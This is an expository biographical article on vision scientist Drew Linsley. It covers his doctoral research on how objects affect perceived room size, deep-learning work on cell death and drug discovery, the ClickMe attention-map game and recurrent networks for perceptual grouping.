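# Drew Linsley: from cognitive neuroscience to vision models that see as people do

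## Who Drew Linsley is and the posts he has held

Drew Linsley is a vision scientist and Assistant Professor (Research) at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. He builds computer models of sight that borrow from biology, and he uses such models to study the brain. Throughout his work, he asks whether studying biological vision can improve AI and whether AI can help explain the brain. He states these questions in nearly the same words on his Brown University site.

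The first half of the question led him to networks with feedback connections like those of the visual cortex, and to ClickMe, an online game that collected half a million maps of what people consider important in a picture. The second half has turned out harder than it looked ten years ago. For a time, networks that were better at labelling photographs were also better at predicting how neurons in the primate brain respond, so vision scientists could hope that progress in AI would also explain biology. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argued in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this is no longer true and that vision science must now develop its own methods. They posted the article in April 2025, and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* printed it in 2026.

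### Training and posts

Linsley received a BA from Hamilton College in 2008 and a PhD from Boston College in 2016, according to his Brown University staff profile, *Linsley, Drew*. At Boston College he studied cognitive and computational neuroscience under Sean MacEvoy and ran experiments on how people recognise rooms.

He then went to Brown as a postdoctoral fellow. In October 2017 he introduced himself to colleagues in the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* and named Thomas Serre as his reason for moving. He already wanted to design computer-vision algorithms that draw on knowledge of the visual system, and then apply the same algorithms to recordings from neurons.

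Serre is a professor of computer science and of cognitive and psychological sciences, and he also holds a chair at an AI institute in Toulouse. He took an engineering degree in France, then earned a doctorate in neuroscience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006. According to Brown University's *Thomas Serre*, his group studies biological and artificial vision together to try to work out which neural computations support visual perception. The combination suited Linsley, who arrived knowing how to run experiments on people and joined a laboratory that also built models. Serre has co-authored nearly all of Linsley's vision papers since.

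In 2017 Linsley gave his affiliation as the Brown Institute for Brain Science, which brings together brain researchers from departments across the university. Brown renamed it the Carney Institute in 2018 for Robert J. and Nancy D. Carney, who had given $100 million to support it. His papers from before and after the change can therefore carry different names for the same institute.

Brown's profile lists his present title without a starting year, but he held it by June 2024, when Valentine (2024) introduced him as an assistant professor in *AI in Action E518*, a podcast for people who work in data science. There is no sign that his post changed during 2026. Older pages call his department Cognitive, Linguistic and Psychological Sciences, while Brown University now calls it Cognitive and Psychological Sciences. His staff profile uses the new name and gives the same rank.

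At American universities, "(Research)" in a faculty title usually marks a post outside the tenure track, the path to a permanent professorship. The holder mostly does research, teaches less than other faculty, and typically depends on grants for much of their salary. Brown University's list of Carney Institute faculty includes two associate professors in the same biology department, only one of whom has "(Research)" in the title.

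Linsley teaches an introductory programming course, according to his Brown profile, and a graduate course on computational vision, according to his own site. He also organises a workshop series called Beyond Deep Learning and coordinates datathons, where teams analyse a shared dataset. The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's science agency, fund his work. Both supported the 2025 article, as did the Toulouse institute where Serre holds his chair.

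### The basic concepts

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, weighting some more than others, and passes on a result. The program learns the weights by adjusting them over many examples until its answers are mostly right. The networks in Linsley's vision research mostly take in an image and output a label. Researchers usually train and score them on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that spans thousands of object categories, so when people in this field call a network "more accurate", they often mean that it scores higher on ImageNet.

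Most such networks are feedforward, meaning that information passes through the layers once, from input to output. A recurrent network feeds activity back and updates it over several steps, so a unit's first response can change once its neighbours have responded. The brain has many feedback connections, and Linsley tried to use such connections in his first models at Brown.

The ventral visual cortex, a chain of brain areas that supports the recognition of objects and scenes, is the most relevant part of the brain here. In monkeys it ends in inferotemporal cortex, where researchers can record directly from neurons with electrodes. In people they more often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers often compare a network with a brain by showing both the same pictures, fitting the network's units to the recorded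 responses with linear regression, and testing how well the fitted units predict responses left out of the fit.

A good score on ImageNet doesn't show how a network arrived at its labels. An importance map helps by marking which parts of an image an observer relies on to recognise what the image shows. Researchers can make one for a person by asking which parts matter, or for a network by calculating how much its decision would shift if each pixel changed slightly. An observer's visual strategy is the features it uses and how it uses them, and two observers can give the same label by different strategies. Linsley, Feng and Serre show that some networks rely on watermarks and backgrounds where people look at the object itself.

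"Alignment" is now better known in the sense used in most writing on AI safety, where an aligned system is one whose goals and conduct match what people intend. Linsley uses the word more narrowly, calling a vision model aligned with humans to the degree that its visual strategies, errors or internal responses match those of people or other primates. When he writes on his site that networks are becoming less aligned with human vision as they grow more accurate, he is making a claim about perception, which does not directly imply anything about whether a system will do as it is told. A model could attend to exactly the parts of a scene that a person would and still serve a harmful purpose. The neural harmonizer, his later method for training networks towards human importance maps, aligns them only in this perceptual sense.

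### Biomedical work

Linsley has also applied deep networks to medicine and cell biology. His publications include work on grading prostate cancer from biopsies and on drug effects in models of motor neurone disease. His most sustained collaboration in these fields has been with Steven Finkbeiner, who directs the Center for Systems and Therapeutics at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco. Finkbeiner specialises in robotic microscopy, in which a machine images the same living cells repeatedly over days. In 2026 Finkbeiner received an innovation award for work on AI and automated microscopes, announced in Gladstone Institutes' *SLAS Honors Scientific Excellence at its Record-Breaking 2026 International Conference and Exhibition*.

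Drew Linsley and Jeremy Linsley, then at Gladstone, shared first authorship of *Superhuman cell death detection with biomarker-optimized neural networks* (2021). They and their colleagues trained a network to detect dead neurons in images from a robotic microscope, which takes far more pictures than people can inspect.

The team found an ingenious way to label the training images without relying on people, whose mistakes the network would have learned. They made rat neurons produce two fluorescent proteins. A green one fills the cell and shows its shape, and a red one brightens when calcium inside the cell reaches a level that living neurons never show. The ratio of red to green therefore separates live neurons from dead ones. The team took 53,638 live and 22,533 dead neurons, discarded ambiguous cases, and trained a standard network, already trained on ImageNet, to predict these live or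 dead labels from the green image alone, so it had to find signs of death in the cell's shape.

The network agreed with the calcium sensor on 96.4% of 478,987 neurons. On 3,000 images in balanced batches, it scored 90.3%, compared with 79% to 86% for four trained human curators, and worked about a hundred times faster than they did. The network and the human consensus were both wrong on more than 9% of those images, which suggests that shape alone is sometimes not enough to classify a neuron.

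The team then used importance maps, a kind of tool that Linsley also uses in vision research, to find which parts of the image the network relied on. The maps highlighted the cell membrane and the region around the nucleus. To check that these regions drove the decisions, the researchers replaced them with noise, one at a time. Without the inner part of the cell body, the network often reclassified dead neurons as live, and it depended on that region for nearly all the dead neurons that it had detected and people had missed. Wang, Linsley and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Fluorescently labeled nuclear morphology is highly informative of neurotoxicity* with a network that detects death from a fluorescent label in the nucleus.

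The network's "superhuman" label holds for rat neurons, but less well for other cells. On mouse neurons, the network was about as good as people, with no consistent lead. On human motor neurons, grown from the cells of healthy volunteers and of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, its overall accuracy was 86.1%, but it recognised only 41.4% of the dead cells. On balanced samples it averaged 70%, no better than the human curators.

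The whole benefit of the network in this study was that it used features people ignore, the same property that makes a network a poor model of people in Linsley's vision papers. Linsley, Feng and Serre grant that unfamiliar strategies may be very valuable in biomedical image analysis, but hold that they are less useful for understanding brains.

In language and image recognition, networks have improved predictably as developers enlarged them and gave them more data, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. In *Neural scaling laws for phenotypic drug discovery*, Linsley, Griffin and colleagues (2023) next looked for one in the search for new medicines. They used a public collection of microscope images of human bone-cancer cells, which laboratories had treated with 116,750 different compounds and then stained to show the parts of the cell. From part of this collection they built a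 test with four tasks. From the look of the treated cells, a model had to identify the drug's mechanism of action, the molecule it acts on, the compound itself, or compounds that act on the same target as a deleted gene.

They trained 1,876 networks, varying the depth, the width and the amount of data. The networks worked on numerical summaries of the cells, not the raw pictures. Some learned a task directly. Others first learned to work out which molecule had changed the cells' appearance, a general exercise the team called the inverse biological process. The team then froze these networks and trained only a small add-on for each task.

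More data improved the directly supervised networks only up to a point, images of additional compounds made no difference, and larger networks did little better than small ones. Out of 1,282 possible mechanisms of action, the best of these networks included the correct one among its ten guesses 36.08% of the time, compared with 52.62% for the best network trained with the preliminary exercise. For naming the target, the figures were 51.03% and 67.95%. Networks trained with the exercise also improved steadily as they were trained on more compounds. However, the exercise did not guarantee a good result, and the worst score on the mechanism task, 12.09%, came from a network that used the exercise but had very few repeat images of each compound.

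So scale helped only with a suitable training task. Linsley's later proposals for vision similarly call for large networks, but with different data and different things to learn.

Linsley and colleagues also estimated the cost of reaching perfect accuracy on mechanisms. If their scaling law held that far, which nobody has tested, the collection would need about 3.25 million more compounds. At $100 each, the compounds would cost $325 million, not counting the experiments. The team called this out of reach and suggested richer data instead, including time-lapse imaging of single cells, the method used in the 2021 study.

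Operant BioPharma, the San Francisco company listed beside Brown in Linsley's affiliations on the 2023 paper, was in the same business. As of June 2024, he was its co-founder and chief executive. Valentine described its product as an AI-guided robotic microscope for designing drugs by watching diseases develop in cells and intervening in them. The company was concentrating on neurodegenerative and kidney diseases and planned to license its discoveries. The public record of Operant stops there, and it is unclear whether the company still operates or whether Linsley still runs it.

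## Doctoral research at Boston College: how people recognise rooms

A person can tell a kitchen from a bathroom at a glance, using both the objects in the room, such as a stove or a toilet, and its spatial properties, such as its size and layout. When Linsley began his doctorate, the standard view was that the visual system processes these two kinds of information separately, and that they come together only at the end, in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, when the person decides what kind of room it is. In his dissertation, *A Revised Framework for Human Scene Recognition*, Linsley (2016) argued that the two influence each other earlier, while the person is still perceiving the room. He called this crosstalk.

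He uses the example of an unusually large bathroom to show why crosstalk might be useful. The toilet and shower suggest a bathroom, but the size fits a kitchen better, and resolving this conflict may take time and lead to mistakes. If seeing the toilet makes the room seem closer in size to an ordinary bathroom, the conflict is smaller.

Sean MacEvoy, who supervised the work, had approached the question by studying objects. In a study reported in Boston College's newspaper (Sullivan, 2011), he and Russell Epstein of the University of Pennsylvania scanned people's brains as they looked at kitchens, bathrooms, intersections and playgrounds, and separately as they looked at single objects. Linsley later cited the study as evidence that people recognise rooms less well when informative objects such as refrigerators and toilets are missing. MacEvoy's curriculum vitae (2023) lists Linsley as a graduate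 advisee from 2011 to 2016. Linsley and MacEvoy published the bathroom experiment in *Cerebral Cortex* in 2014, and it became the first chapter of Linsley's thesis.

### The bathroom experiment

Linsley and MacEvoy used aftereffects to test how big a room looks to people. Someone who has just seen a long run of huge rooms tends to judge an ordinary room as small, and the reverse happens after a run of tiny rooms. A more obvious test would be to hide the objects in a picture and ask people how big the room looks, but some people might take the patches that hide the objects for unknown furniture, and others for empty space.

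They collected 500 photographs of bathrooms, and online raters arranged them by how spacious they looked. The most and least spacious fifths became the adapting rooms. Each block of the experiment began with 100 photographs of either very large or very small bathrooms, each flashed eight times over 160 seconds in total. Participants then rated the spaciousness of 30 medium-sized bathrooms, with ten more seconds of adapting rooms before each one. In half of the blocks, scrambled patches hid the toilets, sinks, baths and showers in the adapting rooms, but never in the rooms being rated.

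The aftereffects appeared as expected, but they were smaller when the objects in the extreme rooms were visible. Aftereffects of this kind generally grow with the perceived difference between the adapting picture and the one that follows, so the smaller aftereffects imply that people perceived the extreme rooms as less extreme. Large bathrooms seemed smaller with their objects in view, and small bathrooms seemed larger. If the objects had merely taken up floor space, they should have made every room seem smaller. Linsley and MacEvoy named this pull towards the average "centripetal bias".

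This result comes from 34 people, after the researchers excluded a 35th whose answers hardly varied. If hiding the objects had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one they found would have appeared 1.8% of the time for large bathrooms and 0.2% of the time for small ones.

Four more groups took part in variants of the experiment. Linsley put the total at 119 participants, although the group sizes he listed add up to 129. Hiding refrigerators, sinks and stoves strengthened the aftereffect of small kitchens but not of large ones, and the researchers stopped testing the large-kitchen group at 17 people when they saw no trend. They suggested that large kitchens contain so many other identifying objects that hiding three kinds still leaves plenty. Large kitchens did contain more objects that people associate with the room, about seven on average compared with five in large bathrooms.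 The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but they then tested it with computer-generated kitchens whose contents they controlled, and the bias appeared in both directions.

### What the brain scans showed

Linsley and MacEvoy also scanned 13 people with fMRI, but excluded one from the analysis for moving too much. The participants saw large, small and average bathrooms tinted grey or blue, and only had to report the colour. The large and small rooms appeared both with and without their telling objects.

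The analysis centred on the parahippocampal place area (PPA), a part of the ventral visual cortex that responds more to scenes than to single objects. Each kind of room produces a pattern of activity across this area, and the distance between two patterns measures how differently the area responds to two kinds of room. In the right hemisphere, the patterns for large and small bathrooms were closer to the pattern for average ones when the objects were visible. Average rooms always appeared with their objects visible, so this result alone could have come from a difference between pictures with and without patches. But the patterns for large and small bathrooms were also closer to each other when the objects were visible, which that difference would not explain.

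Linsley also plotted the patterns along the dimensions that best accounted for the distances between them. One dimension mostly separated rooms with patches from rooms without, so part of the effect came from the patches themselves. Another ordered the rooms by size, and along this dimension too, the extreme rooms lay closer to the average when their objects were visible. No other scene or object area that he examined fully matched the behavioural results, and the left PPA did not even reliably distinguish large bathrooms from small ones. When he searched the whole brain, he found the effect at the front of the right PPA and in a small cluster in the right frontal lobe.

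People might instead recognise the room first and then see its size as more typical, which would be feedback from the decision and not crosstalk. Linsley thought this unlikely, since the participants in the scanner saw only bathrooms and would have known each room was a bathroom even without seeing the toilet. That is a good argument against feedback from a conscious decision, but it doesn't rule out feedback within the visual system. The scanner imaged the brain once every three seconds, far too slowly to show whether objects affected the first response to a room or a later one. Linsley also left open whether the pull was towards the average bathroom or the average indoor room, because his largest bathrooms were probably larger than both and his smallest were probably smaller than both.

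The pair's other 2014 paper, *Evidence for participation by object-selective visual cortex in scene category judgments*, studied the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds strongly to objects. Damage to this area impairs object recognition, yet earlier studies had found that damaging or disrupting it can improve scene recognition, which is odd if objects help people to recognise scenes. Linsley and MacEvoy (2014) scanned people as they categorised indoor scenes whose objects gave no real clue to the category, and cued them to judge sometimes by the objects and sometimes by the space. Activity in the object area predicted people's answers better when they were judging by objects, and activity in the PPA predicted them better when they were judging by space. If the object area had merely reflected the decision, the cue should have made no difference. The object area therefore seems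 to contribute to the judgment, at least when people rely on objects.

### Learning which objects go with which spaces

If objects affect how large a room looks, the visual system must have learned which objects belong in rooms of which size. Linsley tested this with two made-up kinds of room that nobody could have known beforehand. The smaller rooms contained a chair, a cart and a dresser, and the larger ones a bench, a radiator and a barrel. One group of online participants saw the rooms with these objects during training, while a control group saw only scrambled shapes. Both groups then sorted rooms with scrambled objects into the two kinds, which they could do only by size.

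In the first experiment, the people who had seen the objects were right 55.7% of the time, while the control group scored 50.0%, as expected from guessing. The advantage was about seven percentage points when both groups had to compare the sizes of the rooms during training, and fell just short of statistical significance when the rooms came in random order. Linsley concluded that size had led people to "fill in" the missing objects, but he did not measure what they perceived. A simpler explanation may be that seeing the objects helped that group learn the size boundary between the two kinds of room.

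In a second fMRI study, Linsley analysed data from 12 people to look for the brain areas that learn such pairings. Parts of the ventral visual cortex and a region of the right frontal lobe responded more when there were more pairings of object and size to learn. Because of a technical fault, all but one of the participants saw the types of room in the same order, though Linsley thought this could not explain the result.

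### Two network models

All the experiments so far had hidden some of the objects, so the visual system might use crosstalk only when information is missing. In chapter 4, Linsley used deep neural networks to find out whether crosstalk also helps with ordinary pictures.

He first trained two image-recognition networks on photographs of bathrooms, kitchens, offices and bedrooms. One received small patches of each photograph, to encourage it to pick up objects, and the other received the whole picture at low resolution, to encourage it to pick up layout. The division was rough, since neither network was separately taught what an object or a layout is. He then fed their outputs into two simpler networks that classified the type of room. The "independent" model received both sets of features side by side and combined them only when it classified the room, in line with the standard view. The "crosstalk"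 model first grouped features that tended to occur together, such as those responding to showers and to small rooms. For each picture, it kept only the strongest feature in a group and set the rest to their average value, so that the clearest cue dominated.

Linsley tested both models on the bathroom pictures from the scanning study. Only the crosstalk model showed the centripetal bias, though he had not trained it to do so. He then recruited 60 people online, 20 for each of three conditions, to sort pictures into the four types of room. The pictures were intact or had one or two telling objects hidden. He used a correlation to measure how closely each model's answers matched people's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.

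| | Intact rooms | One object hidden | Two objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, independent model | 0.576 | 0.460 | 0.378 |
| Correlation with people, crosstalk model | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.408 |
| Partial correlation, independent model | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Partial correlation, crosstalk model | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.093 |
| Errors, independent model | 22.5% | 33.5% | 35.5% |
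| Errors, crosstalk model | 18.5% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| Errors, people | 19.81% | 27.60% | 31.56% |

The plain correlations are hard to interpret, because a person and a model that are both usually right will agree most of the time, however differently they work. The partial correlation removes the agreement that the correct answers already account for, so what remains mostly reflects whether the person and the model make the same mistakes. For intact rooms, this lowers the correlations from nearly 0.6 to about 0.1, and the crosstalk model's lead is statistically significant but tiny, at 0.009. Squaring the partial correlations shows that the model without crosstalk accounts for about 1.1% of the remaining variation in people's answers, and the model with crosstalk for about 1.3%. The difference is larger when objects are hidden, though the match with people is still weak.

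The gain in accuracy is more substantial, at four percentage points for intact rooms. Some of it came from simply discarding features. When Linsley made the independent model discard the same share of its features at random, its errors fell from 22.5% to 21%, which left the crosstalk model 2.5 points ahead. He reported this control for accuracy but not for the match with people. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that crosstalk can help a network to recognise ordinary rooms, but only slight evidence that people recognise rooms in this way.

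### What later research has found

Later work supports the idea that objects change how the visual cortex represents a scene, but raises doubts about when this happens. In *Objects sharpen visual scene representations*, Brandman and Peelen (2023) used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity many times a second. They showed 28 people photographs of scenes so blurred that it was hard to tell indoors from outdoors without a clearly visible object. A program trained on brain responses to sharp scenes without these objects was better at telling from brain responses whether a blurred scene was indoors or outdoors when the object was present. It could not do this from responses to the objects alone, so the objects seem to have sharpened the brain's response to the background.

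However, the improvement appeared about 310 to 330 milliseconds after the picture came on, and the program could already identify the type of blurred scene from about 200 milliseconds. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain*, had found a signal for the size of a scene at about 250 milliseconds. The pictures and tasks differed, so the times are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that objects adjust an existing representation of the scene, whereas Linsley had proposed that objects shape the representation as it forms. Brandman and Peelen also found the effect mostly on the left side of the brain, as in their earlier fMRI study, while Linsley found his in the right PPA.

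Some evidence also supports an influence in the other direction, from scenes to objects. *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex*, published in January 2026, found that the surrounding scene altered how the visual cortex represented an object's orientation, and attributed this to feedback from higher areas.

The clearest evidence against early crosstalk comes from *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* (2023), an fMRI study of 19 people. Participants judged how often pictured animals and scenes would normally go together. The visual cortex kept animals and scenes clearly separate, even when they often occur together in life, and context had effects only in frontal and parietal areas. This is closer to the standard view that Linsley had challenged. However, the study did not test whether an object changes the apparent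 size of a room, so it does not refute the bathroom result. Together, these studies make it likely that objects and scenes affect each other in perception, but more through feedback than through the fast, one-way process that Linsley favoured.

### Links to the work at Brown

Linsley had allowed for something like this at the end of chapter 4, where he wrote that his crosstalk model might be imitating another mechanism, "such as recurrent computations in networks of neurons". He went on to build recurrent networks at Brown. That work may have started with this idea, but the connection is an inference from a single clause in the thesis.

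He ran all the scans for his dissertation at Brown University's MRI facility, so he also knew Brown, at least as a place to collect data, before he joined it. Whether this influenced his move is a guess.

The thesis also shows what he believed about AI and the brain at the time. In the introduction, he wrote that the better a network is at recognising images, the more its internal responses resemble those of the human ventral visual cortex. He was repeating a common view, and cited six papers for it, five of them from 2013 and 2014. He also suggested a reason for the resemblance. Healthy people all have the same visual areas in roughly the same places, and he took this as a sign that recognition has a single best solution, on which every brain converges. A network trained to recognise images as well as possible should then come to resemble the brain without anyone copying it. His later experiments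 at Brown counted against that expectation.

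## First projects at Brown: human attention maps and recurrent networks

In his 2017 profile for the Carney Institute for Brain Science, Linsley called the chance to come to Brown "a no-brainer", because the university had leading people in both neuroscience and AI and supported its trainees well. He planned to apply ideas from each field to the other, and he began with two projects. In one, he used online games to learn which parts of a picture people need to recognise it, and then trained networks to use the same parts. In the other, he and Junkyung Kim, who also worked in Serre's laboratory, built networks with feedback connections.

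### Clicktionary

By 2017, networks could name objects in photographs almost as accurately as people, but it was unclear whether they used the same visual strategy. In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) tested this with a two-player game called Clicktionary. Todd Zickler of Harvard had suggested the idea.

One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, while the other, the student, sees a blank screen and a box for typing guesses. The teacher drags the mouse over the parts that seem most informative, and small squares of the photograph appear in the same places on the student's screen. The round ends when the student names the object, and the fewer squares a pair needs, the better its score. Once the teacher starts, squares keep appearing at the cursor, each close to the last, so the teacher can't scatter them over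 the picture. A picture's importance map shows the average number of squares that pairs placed on each pixel.

Players agreed closely about what mattered. When the researchers split the 46 players in the first experiment into random halves, the two halves' maps had a rank correlation of 0.88. They then compared the human maps with those of VGG16, a standard feedforward network, and the result depended on how they calculated the network's map. A method that traces the decision back through the layers gave a correlation of 0.33. Another, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each pixel, gave 0.03, no better than chance. Linsley and colleagues concluded that people and networks use different strategies, which is probably right, since even 0.33 is less than half the agreement among people. But they tested only one network, and two methods that give such different results can't both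 describe its strategy well.

In a third experiment, the maps also differed from a dataset that estimates gaze from mouse movements, with a correlation of only 0.14.

### ClickMe

Clicktionary needed two people online at the same time, and it produced maps for only a few hundred pictures. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student with a deep neural network and called the new game ClickMe. They presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2019.

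A ClickMe player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints over the most informative parts. The network receives only those parts, plus a margin that roughly doubles the area of each painted patch and makes the image easier to classify. The round ends when the right label is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earn more points, and rounds that time out earn none. The network succeeded in about half of the rounds, but the researchers kept the maps from all of them.

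The game ran from February to September 2017, with gift cards for the best players. It drew 1,235 people, who played 380 pictures each on average and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. They mostly painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and favoured parts of vehicles such as wheels and engines.

Practice didn't seem to teach players to mark what helped the network instead of what they themselves found important. The network answered correctly in 53.64% of the 200 most active players' first half of rounds and 53.61% of their second half. Two players' maps of the same picture had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of unrelated pictures. Unrelated maps resemble each other partly because players mark the middle of the picture more often, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes to the position of objects in ImageNet photographs.

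The researchers also checked that the marked parts were enough for recognition. They flashed pictures to 120 people, who had about half a second to decide whether each one showed an animal. People reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible when ClickMe maps determined which parts were shown, but they needed the whole picture when the gaze dataset did.

### Training a network on the maps

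An attention module is a part of a network that strengthens some of the network's activity and weakens the rest. The one in this study had two branches. One branch averaged each feature over the whole picture to work out which features mattered, and the other worked out which positions mattered. The module combined the two results and multiplied the layer's activity by them. The team put six such modules into ResNet-50, a feedforward network with 50 layers, and trained it to minimise

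$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{R_l}{\|R_l\|} - \frac{A_l}{\|A_l\|} \right\|$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $R_l$ is the human map resized to fit layer $l$, and $A_l$ is the module's own attention map at that layer. Dividing each map by its overall size means that only the pattern counts. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to matching the human maps, and a value of 6 improved both labeling accuracy and the match.

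The table gives results on pictures the team kept out of training. A match of 100 is the average agreement between two players, and maps of unrelated pictures have a match of about 31.

| Network | Wrong labels | Match with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.68% | 43.61 |
| ResNet-50, maps applied without a module | 61.32% | 31.18 |
| ResNet-50 with attention modules | 53.90% | 64.21 |
| The same, trained on boxes around the painted area | 58.14% | 76.42 |
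| The same, trained on the full maps | 49.29% | 88.56 |

The maps therefore cut errors by 4.6 percentage points beyond what the modules achieved alone. Their detail mattered, because plain boxes made the network's labels less accurate. The network's high match with people is less surprising, since the team had trained it to match them. In a stronger test on 2,055 pictures from a different dataset, the overlap between the network's attention and the objects' outlines rose from 0.03 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. In an early report on the project, *Large-scale discovery of visual features for object recognition* (2017), the team had already found that training with the maps made networks rely less on the background.

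Accuracy improved much less on the full ImageNet training set, where the error rate fell from 27.28% to 26.17%. Only about 16% of those pictures had maps, so it is hard to tell whether maps help less when labelled pictures are plentiful or whether there were too few maps.

### ClickMe since 2018

The neural harmonizer later used the maps to train many kinds of networks. Researchers also use maps from both games to measure how closely a network's strategy matches people's. By January 2025, Jay Gopal, a student in Brown's combined undergraduate and medical programme, was leading the design and development of a new version of the game, according to the Carney Institute for Brain Science. He named Linsley among his mentors in an interview with The American Bazaar (2025).

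Gopal wants many maps for every picture in ImageNet, so that the team can measure how much players agree and average their maps into one. The 2017 game produced only about 2.4 maps per picture and covered a small part of ImageNet. In the same interview, Serre said a game can collect around ten million annotations from thousands of people, compared with about ten thousand in a traditional laboratory experiment. The site still attracts players with weekly prizes of $10 to $50, according to Brown University's *What is ClickMe?*. The US National Science Foundation, which helps fund the project, reports tens of millions of interactions with the website in *Training AI to see more like humans*.

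### Pathfinder

Some visual tasks depend more on how the parts of a picture connect than on which parts matter. For example, to follow one line on a subway map, a person has to track which piece connects to the next. In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested networks for this ability with a task they adapted from a psychology experiment and called Pathfinder.

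Each Pathfinder image shows white dashes on a black background. The dashes form two long, winding curves and many shorter ones, which serve as distractors. Two white dots mark either both ends of one long curve or one end of each, and the network has to decide whether the dots lie on the same curve. Every image contains two long curves with loose ends, so the network can't get the answer from any single spot. The researchers made a million images for each of three curve lengths: 6, 9 and 14 dashes. The number of possible shapes grows exponentially with length.

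People find this easy, but it is awkward for a feedforward network. A unit in the first layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, and a unit in the next layer combines several patches, so it covers a little more. To compare two distant dots, the network needs enough layers for some unit to cover both dots and everything between them. It has to learn separate weights for each layer and recognise a huge variety of curves.

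A recurrent layer can solve the problem by passing activity between neighbouring units:

1. The image activates units wherever there is a dash, whether on the target curve or on a distractor.
2. Units near one of the dots excite neighbours whose dashes continue the same line, and suppress neighbours whose dashes don't fit.
3. The newly excited units do the same to their own neighbours, using the same weights.
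4. After enough repeats, the activity has spread along the whole curve, and the network can check whether it includes the other dot.

A longer curve then needs more steps but no more weights. Consistent with this, the recurrent network needed at least four steps for curves of 6 dashes, six for 9, and eight for 14. People also take longer when the dots are further apart along a curve.

### The horizontal gated recurrent unit

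Horizontal connections link units in the same layer, and the visual cortex has many of them. Linsley had already worked with David Mély and Serre on a model of such a circuit, which accounted for a variety of visual illusions. Anatomical data constrained the connections in that model. Linsley, Kim and their colleagues turned the model into a layer that could learn its connections from examples, and named it the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU).

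Leaving out one gate and a scaling factor, each step works like this:

$$A_t = \tanh\big(X - (W * H_{t-1})(\alpha H_{t-1} + \mu)\big)$$

$$B_t = \tanh\big(\kappa A_t + \beta (W * A_t) + \omega A_t (W * A_t)\big)$$

$$H_t = (1 - g_t) H_{t-1} + g_t B_t$$

$X$ is the layer's input from the image, which stays the same at every step, and $H_t$ is the layer's activity after step $t$. The term $W * H_{t-1}$ is a weighted sum of the activity of each unit's neighbours, with weights $W$ that depend on their position and the features they respond to. The first line subtracts this sum from the input as inhibition, and the part with $\alpha$ makes the inhibition depend on the unit's own activity. The second line sums the neighbours' activity again, as excitation. In the third line, the gate $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, sets how much of the old activity to replace. The function $\tanh$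 keeps activity between -1 and 1, and the network learns the remaining constants.

A single hGRU layer with eight steps solved all three versions of Pathfinder, and its accuracy hardly fell as the curves grew longer. A standard gated recurrent unit and versions of the hGRU without some of the terms above did worse. The researchers reported the sizes of the other networks as multiples of the hGRU's parameter count, where parameters are the values that a network learns.

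| Network | Parameters relative to the hGRU | Curves of 14 dashes |
|---|---|---|
| hGRU, one layer, eight steps | 1 | Solved |
| Simple feedforward networks, one to five layers | 1 to 10 | Mostly failed; one came close |
| U-Net, cut to a fifth of its size | About 70 | Solved |
| Fully convolutional network | 200 | Solved |
| U-Net | More than 350 | Solved |
| SegNet | 400 | Solved |
| ResNet-152 | Nearly 1,000 | Solved |

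U-Net, SegNet and the fully convolutional network are feedforward networks designed to label every pixel of an image, and ResNet-152 has 152 layers. Linsley and colleagues stressed that the closest competitors needed at least 200 times as many parameters as the hGRU. In their additional tests, a U-Net cut to a fifth of its size still solved the task with about 70 times as many, so the hGRU's advantage is smaller than the main figures suggest, though still large.

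The team also compared the hGRU with people on an older task, in which they had to find a line of dashes among randomly oriented ones. Both did worse as the gaps between the dashes grew. The human data came from only two participants, so this is a weak test of whether the hGRU works the way people do.

### Two kinds of feedback

The cortex also has top-down connections, which carry activity from later visual areas back to earlier ones. In *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019) asked what each kind of feedback is good for. Kim and Linsley, who contributed equally, presented the study in 2020. They tested networks by making a task steadily more variable and watching where accuracy broke down. Kim had earlier used this method with Serre to study how networks judge whether two shapes are the same.

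For this study they made a companion to Pathfinder called cluttered ABC. Each image shows two distorted letters, often overlapping, and the task is to judge whether two dots lie on the same letter. A stroke of one letter can run straight into the other, so following the strokes doesn't work well, and it helps to know what letters look like.

The researchers built a network with both kinds of feedback, then removed one kind at a time. With only horizontal connections, the network solved Pathfinder but performed poorly on even the easiest letters. With only top-down connections, it solved the letters but got worse at Pathfinder as the curves grew longer. The full network solved both. When the two letters didn't touch, or differed in brightness, every network solved the task, which suggests that top-down feedback was useful because of the overlap.

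None of the feedforward networks learned both tasks from the same limited sets of images (60,000 for Pathfinder and 45,000 for the letters). The deepest ones learned Pathfinder but not the letters, while a shallower one and a U-Net did the opposite.

Linsley and his colleagues also collected answers from 648 people, who had about a second to judge each image. As Linsley had done in his thesis, the researchers used partial correlations to remove the agreement that comes simply from answering correctly.

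| Network | Pathfinder | Cluttered ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of feedback | 0.425 | 0.437 |
| Horizontal only | 0.487 | – |
| Top-down only | – | 0.376 |
| Best feedforward network | 0.290 | 0.190 |

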